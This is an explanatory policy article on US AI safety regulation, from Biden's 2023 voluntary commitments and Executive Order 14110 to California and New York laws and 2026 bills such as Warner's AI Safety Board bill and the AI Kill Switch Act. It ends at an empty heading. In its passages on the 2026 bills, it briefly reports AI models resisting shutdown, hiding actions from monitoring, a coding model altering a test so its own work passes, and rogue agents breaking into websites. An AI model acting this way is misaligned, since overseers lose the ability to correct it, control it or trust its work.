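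Democrats have reason to share the more serious worry behind Welborn's remark. Inspectors who can block a model have power over a technology that many people use to find information and write, and a president could pressure them to favor friendly companies or punish a chatbot for its political answers. If Congress created such inspectors in 2027 and put them in an ordinary executive agency, Trump's appointees would direct them until January 2029. Obama recognized a similar danger in 2023, when he said that government should generally stay out of regulating speech. He has not yet said how the law would limit his inspectors to safety.

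## Biden and Harris: voluntary promises and an executive order

In May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of leading AI companies and told them that the private sector had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of its products. She reminded them that they had to obey existing laws, but no federal statute required a developer to test a powerful model before releasing it. The administration's main AI documents up to then, a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and a framework for managing AI risks, were only advice.

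President Biden had taken the same position in April. In *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, Biden (2023) said technology companies were responsible for making their products safe before releasing them to the public, and he cited social media as a warning. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he said that it remained to be seen but that "it could be."

### The July 2023 commitments

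On July 21, 2023, seven companies made a set of promises to the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments:

1. Test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to copy themselves, using both staff and outside experts. The industry calls this red-teaming.
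2. Share information about dangers, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests.
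7. Give priority to research on bias, privacy and other social risks.
8. Build frontier AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The last of these committed the companies to something they already wanted to do. The first and sixth were more substantial, because they committed companies to look for specific dangers and publish much of what they found. But no company promised to withhold a model that did badly in the tests, and nobody outside the companies had the job of checking. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* pointed out that the commitments were unenforceable. The government had some indirect leverage, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. But the commission would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "prioritize" research.

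The commitments also covered less than they seemed to, because those about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released. The text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the existing models, so the chatbots people were using that summer were exempt. Nor did the commitments limit how widely developers could distribute a model that could threaten national security. Tim Fist thought developers should probably face such limits, in comments published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank that studies security.

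Eight more companies joined in September. ExecutiveBiz's *8 Companies Commit to White House's Responsible AI Development Efforts* lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Their version of the commitments, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to any generative model more powerful than that company's best existing model. Under the July wording, several of these companies would have promised very little, because they were unlikely to overtake GPT-4.

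The companies later kept their promises unevenly, but the administration had never presented the promises as enough. Biden said that managing AI's risks would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight," according to a White House transcript. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

### How Executive Order 14110 worked

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It takes up 36 pages in the official record, and most of it instructs federal agencies. Section 4.2 was the part that bound AI companies directly. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense.

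Under the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a sufficiently large model, or showed an intent to. The company had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured;
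- the results of its safety tests, and anything it had done to improve them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, was to publish guidance on testing. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. This left a large gap, because a company that had tested thoroughly had to report any bad results, while one that had not tested could truthfully report nothing.

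The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. Another emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, was the legal basis for a plan to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

By the end of January 2024, the administration said it was using the Act to compel reports. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

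### Above and below the threshold

The order counted a model as large enough if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Both thresholds were provisional, and the Commerce Department was to replace and update them.

A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024 while the order was in force, had 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

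6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This was a little over a third of the general threshold, so the developer did not have to report the model, although it was one of the most capable open models in the world. Training a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and its developer would have to report it.

The executive order set a lower computing threshold for biological models. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, released a protein model called ESM3 in June 2024 and said training it took roughly 10^24 operations. That was about ten times the biological threshold, though Llama 3.1 had taken more than thirty times as much computing.

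Computing power is a useful trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. But computing power is a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to produce the same abilities with fewer operations. A fixed threshold would gradually miss models it was meant to cover.

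### The agencies' work, and what Biden could not order

The order gave agencies a long list of tasks, many with deadlines of 90 to 270 days. NIST was to write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming. The Energy Department was to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Homeland Security was to assess the same dangers and recommend rules to the president, and the Treasury was to advise banks on AI and cybersecurity. Other sections dealt with labels for AI-generated content, the risks and benefits of freely downloadable models, and visas for foreign AI specialists.

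Biden also used federal research funding to encourage companies selling synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. White House science advisers were to write a screening framework, and agencies that paid for biology research would then require the scientists they funded to buy only from sellers who followed it. Screening remained optional, but sellers who refused would lose a large group of customers.

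The order had considerable limits. It did not require companies to run safety tests, meet a standard or get approval before a release. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a company that reported alarming results. The penalties behind the reporting duty were small by the industry's standards, since willfully refusing to provide information under the Defense Production Act carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Biden also left independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, outside the order's definition of an agency and could only encourage them to act. Only Congress could provide new money. Obama, who had helped to shape the order, called it a beginning.

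### Harris widens the meaning of "existential"

Two days later Harris spoke at the United States embassy in London, the day before she joined a British summit on AI safety. Researchers who call AI an existential risk usually mean that it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks were such threats and needed global action. She then described people AI was already harming: an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. For each, she asked "is that not existential" for the person or, in the father's case, for his family. She also called a flood of disinformation existential for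 democracy.

Harris's definition of AI safety was politically shrewd because it covered the concerns of both researchers worried about extinction and campaigners worried about discrimination, who had been competing for attention. Her examples also had identifiable victims, which made them easier to explain to voters than a loss of control over AI that had not happened.

Harris's wording blurred the difference between reversible and irreversible harm, which matters when writing rules. A wrongly cancelled health plan is a disaster for one man, but someone can notice the mistake and restore his insurance, which is impossible after an extinction. The remedies also differ. An insurer's algorithm would fall far below the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the reporting duty Biden had just created would not cover it, though health regulators, discrimination law and the courts might. The executive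 order addressed the two kinds of harm in separate sections.

Harris also announced the US AI Safety Institute to develop standards for testing models. It had no power to demand access to a model, so it relied on companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it examine new models before release. Harris had argued in London that relying on consent was not a permanent answer because, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, their communities and democracy.

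### Objections from Republicans and industry

The main complaint at the time was about Biden's use of emergency powers. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that in December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it inconsistent and concerning. She noted that Biden had not used the same law to speed up environmental permits for computer chip production, a use much closer to the law's original purpose.

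A House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI" on March 21, 2024. The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, objected that developers would have to inform the government if they were even considering a new system. The House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024) also records her fear that new laws would delay life-saving discoveries. She was partly right about the reporting duty, which began when a company showed an intent to develop a model but applied only to models above the thresholds. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute agreed with a Republican member that Congress would be better placed to regulate AI, in an exchange quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*.

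The Act contains a power to gather information, which the Commerce Department had long used to survey industries that supply the military. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, therefore went too far in arguing that the Act was for producing, stockpiling and allocating physical goods, and that demands for information had little to do with those aims. The continuing duty to report on products that did not exist yet was new, but presidents had stretched the Act before. The Washington Times (2024) noted that Biden had used it for vaccines, baby formula and renewable energy. No court settled whether requiring AI reports stretched it too far.

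Testimony in the libertarian Cato Institute's *White House Overreach on AI* raised a more lasting worry, that nobody should assume only people they agree with will use such a power. The testimony was less accurate in saying that the order made companies submit to government-run red-teaming, since they only had to share the results of their own tests. The worry still holds, because a president who can use an emergency law to demand test results can probably use it to demand other things.

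Industry groups added that the order would hurt small companies. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, warned that the order's red tape would keep new competitors out. Suppose a company rents Nvidia H100 chips, the standard AI chip of the time, for $2 to $3 an hour and gets about 40 percent of their rated speed. Reaching the general threshold of 10^26 operations would then cost roughly $140 million to $210 million. A company that can spend that much on one training run is not small, and writing a report would add almost nothing to its bill. Reaching the biological threshold would cost between $140,000 and $210,000, which a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could afford. The objection was therefore weak for general models but fairly strong for biological ones. Small companies could also reasonably fear that later rules would cover smaller models.

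The administration's answer was in the order, which promised a competitive market where "small developers and entrepreneurs" could keep innovating and directed officials to watch for dominant firms using chips, data and computing power against rivals. The administration justified the reporting duty as ensuring that reliable AI was available for national defense and critical infrastructure. Harris rejected what she called the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. That was a fair answer to anyone who opposed all rules, but it did not address the legal complaint, which only a statute could do. Harris had called for one in the same speech.

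### Schumer's attempt at a law

Senate Majority Leader Schumer had started work on legislation before Biden signed the order. In his June 2023 remarks, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he called innovation the "north star" and proposed four other aims: security for the country and its workers; accountability for harms such as the exploitation of children or addicts; protection of democratic foundations, especially elections; and explainability, so that users could learn why a system gave a particular answer.

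These were topics for laws that nobody had written yet. Explainability was the hardest, as Schumer recognized, because even experts often could not say why a model had produced an answer. Congress can require a company to disclose what it knows, but requiring explanations that nobody can give would effectively ban such models or, more likely, encourage companies to make up plausible explanations.

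Schumer thought ordinary hearings, where each senator gets five minutes for questions, were too slow for AI. Instead, he promised a series of "AI Insight Forums," which would do "years of work in a matter of months." He ran them with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The first, on September 13, 2023, brought Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates together with union leaders, civil rights leaders and researchers. More than 150 experts took part in the nine forums, and over 70 senators attended at least one.

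The four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions on May 15, 2024, in a roadmap called *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Their most definite recommendation was to raise government spending on non-defense AI research to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a figure they took from an earlier national commission. They were more tentative about dangerous models. They encouraged companies not to release systems that failed industry standards, but left committees the harder question of when the law should require testing before release. They preferred rules based on what a model could do to rules based on its size, with stand-in measures only where tests fell short, which was a sensible response to the weakness of computing thresholds.

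Reaction to the Senate's AI roadmap was mostly negative (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*), although some in industry, including IBM's chief executive, praised it. Schumer told the Senate that committees would write the legislation and that he hoped to pass laws by the end of the year (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*). He also planned to meet Speaker Johnson. On the same day, the Senate Rules Committee took up three bills on AI in elections, which all had support from both parties but did not become law.

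Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024) already described a comprehensive AI law as unlikely in that Congress. Republicans held the House, Democrats were well short of 60 votes in the Senate, and a presidential election was six months off. Schumer had held the forums because the committees were slow, but after the roadmap came out, most of a year after his June 2023 speech, the subject went back to those committees. The House's bipartisan task force did not report until December 17, 2024, seventeen days before the Congress ended.

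The lack of consensus may have mattered more than the timing. The forums had shown that senators of both parties took AI seriously, but they did not agree on whether a company should have to pass a test before a release. Congress found it much easier to act on a narrow problem with a clear wrongdoer. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and Trump signed it.

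### Biden's farewell and Trump's revocation

In his televised farewell address of January 15, *‘I Want to Warn the Country’*, Biden (2025) said he was as concerned about "the potential rise of a tech-industrial complex" as Dwight Eisenhower had been about the "military-industrial complex" in his own farewell in 1961. Biden linked this danger to an oligarchy of the very rich that he saw taking shape in America. He called AI the most consequential technology of the time, perhaps of all time, and said that without safeguards it could threaten Americans' rights, privacy, work and security. He also insisted that America, not China, must lead in developing it.

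Biden's warning was harsher than anything in his AI policy. His specific complaint was about social media, where he said companies were giving up on fact-checking, and he listed remedies involving taxes, campaign money and government ethics. He proposed no new rule for AI companies. The day before, he had signed another executive order to speed up the building of AI data centers on federal land. He could consistently want a powerful industry and fear its owners, but his administration had relied heavily on those owners' cooperation for two years.

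Trump had campaigned on repealing Executive Order 14110, and he revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The revocation ended the requirement to report large models, and the Commerce Department never completed its permanent rule. Three days later, Trump ordered officials to review all government actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or cancel any that hindered American dominance in AI.

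Much of the less visible work survived. NIST's guidance on generative AI remained available to companies. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the center continued to test models by agreement with their developers. In April 2025 the White House replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI with new ones that kept some of the same requirements, including a chief AI officer in each major agency and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses.

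Trump could not revoke the July 2023 commitments, because they were the companies' own promises. The companies had agreed to keep them until regulation replaced them, and no federal regulation had done so.

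## Democrats who would let AI development continue under mandatory testing

Democratic leaders in Congress mostly want to let AI companies keep building frontier models, but to replace the companies' promises with law. Some would settle for access to a model before its release, while others want examiners inside the companies or federal authority to shut a model down.

### The case for rules without a halt

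The argument for mandatory testing starts from how the country treats other dangerous products. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until federal reviewers have examined its trials, and an aircraft maker can't deliver a new airliner until regulators approve the design, yet both industries still develop new products. "We built protections for nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies," Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said in November 2026, and he asked why the country was waiting with AI (quoted in Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

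Supporters also argue that companies can't be the only judges of their own safety. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked the Senate in September whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. A company that spends two extra months on testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so even a cautious chief executive has a reason to hurry. A rule that binds every company removes much of that pressure.

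Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, makes a national security argument. In prepared remarks quoted in Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), he said the worst failures often came when the government recognized a threat but did not act until after a crisis.

These Democrats also think AI's benefits are worth having. Representative George Whitesides of California says Washington too often presents the choice as doing nothing or banning AI, which he calls a "false choice." He is starting a House caucus on AI safety with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Testing is meant to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, whereas a halt would give up the benefits of the safe models to avoid the risks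 of the dangerous ones.

Letting development continue under mandatory testing assumes that the tests can find the danger and that the developer can keep a model under control until someone has tested it. The second assumption looked weaker by late 2026. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mills reported that researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. If the second group is right, testing a model shortly before release is too late.

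### What California and New York require

Democratic governors had to decide on such rules before Congress did. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's executive order, as well as expensive modifications of those models.

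Developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

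Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to regulating models based on their size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not a model was used in a risky setting. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, had also opposed the bill.

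Newsom was right that computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but that was a reason to cover more models, and his veto left all of them uncovered. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but changed what the state asked companies to do.

SB 53 requires every developer above the threshold to publish a report when it releases a new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state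 attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the larger developers, at most 0.2 percent of their annual revenue.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly softened. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards* noted that the bill already overlapped with California's transparency rules.

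Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The amendments lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on risky releases. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

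Both governors therefore accepted disclosure requirements but refused to sign a ban on releasing dangerous models. Neither state requires companies to pass an independent test. A company that publishes a weak safety framework and follows it has probably obeyed the law, although its customers, investors and employees can at least read what it promised.

### The AI Safety Board bill

Warner introduced his first testing bill of 2026, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Senate on July 21. It would require companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A company that refused would have a week to withdraw the model and hand over access before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA would issue security guidance, but it could not reject a model, and companies would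 not have to follow the guidance.

Warner's second, tougher bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

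The Trump administration had already invited companies, in a June 2 executive order, to voluntarily let the government examine their models' hacking abilities up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Warner's bill would make this early access mandatory, a bigger change than the roughly two weeks it would add.

On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected, so the Senate never voted on it. Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety, but that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges." He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He described AI as an economic and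 ideological race with China, and warned against legislating hastily or without both parties.

Warner told the Senate he had cut the bill down as far as possible, and that every member he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Schatz, a cosponsor, made his point about share sales. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, cited recent incidents that the companies had disclosed and said the bill could be part of a wider effort to "help us maintain control."

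These replies explain why the companies need supervision, but not who should supervise them, which was Cruz's question. Democrats have reason to share his concern, since Trump's appointees would run the Commerce Department until January 2029. Prompt court review would address some of that concern while keeping the board. Cruz's complaint about haste was fair on procedure, since Warner was asking the Senate to pass a bill that did not yet have a number.

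It was less persuasive as a reason to wait for a better bill. Cruz was negotiating a separate bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who thought it was the only bill with a chance before 2027. On the morning Cruz blocked Warner, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had stalled.

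Two days later Warner promised to keep pushing the AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Schatz had said the Senate should take up AI after the election, in the weeks before the new Congress. By late November he was calling it "absolutely indefensible" to put the subject off until the next year.

### The kill switch bill

Ted Lieu of California, a member of the House Democratic leadership, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Moran on July 23. The bill deals with models already in use. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu wrote. He bases his case on events in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, Anthropic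 could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody until July 1. To Lieu, this showed that Washington had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, where the company offering them had earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The process would work as follows:

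1. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down.
2. A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident." This could be unintended behavior that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. It could also be a model that resisted shutdown, hid its actions from monitoring or pursued a goal that its developer and operator did not intend.
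3. After an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, from suspending some accounts to a complete shutdown.
4. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an order up to $20 million a day.

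The bill gives companies more legal protection than an improvised export ban, and its penalties are large enough to matter, but its definitions are less satisfactory. Models fairly often pursue small unintended goals, such as when a coding program alters a test so that its own work passes. A literal reading of the bill might count this as a loss of control, and only the requirement that the department respond proportionately would keep it from overreacting.

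The bill is also too narrow in places. It excludes anything that happens during "structured testing," so it would not appear to cover a repeat of an incident that had already occurred in a test, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. A new model that a company uses only internally may also be exempt, because it has not yet earned any revenue. Lieu has acknowledged that the bill does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which a company cannot shut down on other people's computers.

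Moran's support shows that this approach can appeal to Republicans who oppose a pause. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Rep. Lieu's office, he said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should," but that people should keep the ability to control what they build.

### Testing, liability and resident examiners

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have worked together on AI since 2023. Their framework that year, published by Blumenthal's office, proposed full licensing. Companies building models such as GPT-4 would have had to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them and require testing before release as a condition of a license.

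Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, is narrower. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to give the Energy Department the information it needs to test them, and could not deploy a model without complying. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no score that a model must reach on the tests. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that if Silicon Valley is right that AI may exceed human intelligence, Congress has to take oversight seriously.

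In a letter on September 15, 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that swarms of rogue AI agents breaking into public websites had removed any lingering doubt about the danger, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley later argued for mandatory testing in The Washington Post on the day that Cruz blocked Warner's bill, which suggests that Hawley, at least, objected more to the bill's design than to testing itself.

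Lori Trahan's bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for licensed private organizations to assess the largest developers. She told a meeting in Washington in September that the bill should "just be the start," and that responsibility for AI safety belonged in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than in the national security agencies. Warner had proposed the NSA for that role two months earlier. Intelligence agencies know more about hacking and weapons, but outsiders would find it much harder to check their judgments.

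In the new Congress, Trahan plans to push for a requirement that independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards. She also wants the law to make clear that companies can be responsible when their AI systems act harmfully, her deputy chief of staff told Reuters in a story that Claims Journal republished as *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Hawley has announced plans for his own liability bill.

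Liability has an advantage over testing because nobody in government has to know in advance what might go wrong. A company that expects to pay for the damage will look for the dangers itself. Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. No developer could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and once the possible damages exceed what a developer could pay, raising them further doesn't make it more careful. Court cases also take years, which is long compared with the time a model stays in use.

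In November, Kelly called for "independent examiners in these companies, now." The closest American model is banking, where federal examiners work inside the largest banks year-round and can see problems before the banks report them. Examiners in an AI laboratory could watch training and internal use, which a test 45 days before release would miss. Kelly did not say in the short statement whether the examiners could halt a release. They would need that power, as would the inspectors Obama suggested two weeks later.

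Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, presented his own plan for regulating AI in an interview with Axios that month. He said voters hate the technology because they fear losing control. That phrase is useful to a candidate because it can mean losing control of a machine or losing any say over one's own job and children.

Three of the main bills have a Republican sponsor:

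| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would oversee companies | Main requirement | Republican sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act | Warner | NSA, with a risk board at a standards agency | Access 21 days before release | None at introduction |
| AI Safety Board bill | Warner, Schatz | Board in the Commerce Department | Access 45 days before release, safety plans, incident reports | None; Cruz objected |
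| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Homeland Security | Ability to shut a model down on order | Moran |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Energy Department | Submit to federal testing before deployment | Hawley |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Commerce Department and licensed private assessors | Published safety framework and outside assessment | Obernolte |

The bills put different agencies in charge, and a company subject to all of them might have to report the same incident to several departments. Democrats also disagree about how much to concede for Republican votes. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in June that some were pursuing compromise and others sweeping regulation.

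### Which danger Democrats talk about

Democrats describe the problem in at least five ways, and each leads toward a different law.

Child safety is the easiest issue to explain to voters. Obama included it in his advice to candidates, and Sen. Warner raised children's privacy and sexual deepfakes in March in his office's *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework* (2026). Rules on these subjects mostly concern products the public already uses, and would not require a company to test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

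Jobs are another of Obama's main subjects and one of four priorities in *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office. The usual remedies for job losses are training and support for workers. Independent testing doesn't protect the job of an accountant whose employer has bought a safe and very capable model.

Democratic leaders now focus most on electricity costs. Chuck Schumer, who expects to be majority leader again, said after the election that protecting consumers from the cost of data centers was among his priorities for 2027. Warner has proposed making large data centers disclose their energy and water use, and tying a valuable tax break to efficiency (Sen. Warner's office, 2026). Households can see their electricity bills rise, so this complaint doesn't depend on predictions about future AI. Of the party's concerns about AI, it also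 has the least to do with how the models behave.

Schatz's remark about share sales concerns corporate power. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Michigan Senate seat in November, campaigned for an independent agency that could police AI companies. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants to question the companies' executives under oath. This concern with corporate power is the closest to what Obama has argued since 2023.

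The risk of losing control of AI was once mainly a subject for researchers, but Lieu built his bill around it, and Kelly and Kim now raise it too. It is the strongest reason for testing models before release, and also for not building some of them at all. Democrats who tell voters that companies cannot control their most advanced systems will have to explain why those companies should be free to build more of them.

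Most politicians raise more than one theme, and Warner's package covers nearly all of them. That breadth helps build a coalition, but Congress could pass only the popular parts. A law on electricity prices, for example, would let Democrats say they had acted on AI but would not change frontier models.

### Can government judge the models?

The most serious practical objection is that officials don't know how to do what these bills require of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem in a critique of an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules. The blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. The institute therefore thinks someone has to develop the methods before the law can require the results.

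Warner's July bill partly followed that order, since its board was to work out which abilities make a model dangerous. But the duty to provide access would have applied before the board had done so, leaving companies to guess which models were covered. The objection is weaker against rules that don't depend on a good test, because a company can report a break-in, keep a shutdown mechanism working or let an examiner read its internal results whether or not scientists agree on how to measure danger.

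The government already has some of the expertise it would need. The Commerce Department's AI center tests models by agreement with their developers, and the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories have deep knowledge of cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. Keeping experts will be harder, because the companies pay more. Trahan's private assessors could pay better than the government, but they would depend on the industry they assess for their income, as auditors and credit rating agencies do. If developers choose their own assessors, lenient ones will attract more business.

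Five Democratic senators, including Kelly and Warner, use the point about competence to argue for a law. They wrote to the administration in August that the government was already making decisions about models and needed a statute to do it predictably. They argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026) that clear standards would "strengthen, not weaken, national security" because companies and their customers would know the rules. The June export controls are good evidence for this, since the government acted without a testing law and the result was a shutdown that affected every user.

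Some critics on the left think new rules are the wrong place to start. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why Democrats were panicking when they could use existing laws. They also suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending investors' money so fast. Existing law can do more about fraud and anticompetitive conduct, but it mostly applies after someone has been harmed, and Trump's appointees decide whether federal agencies enforce it.

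### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

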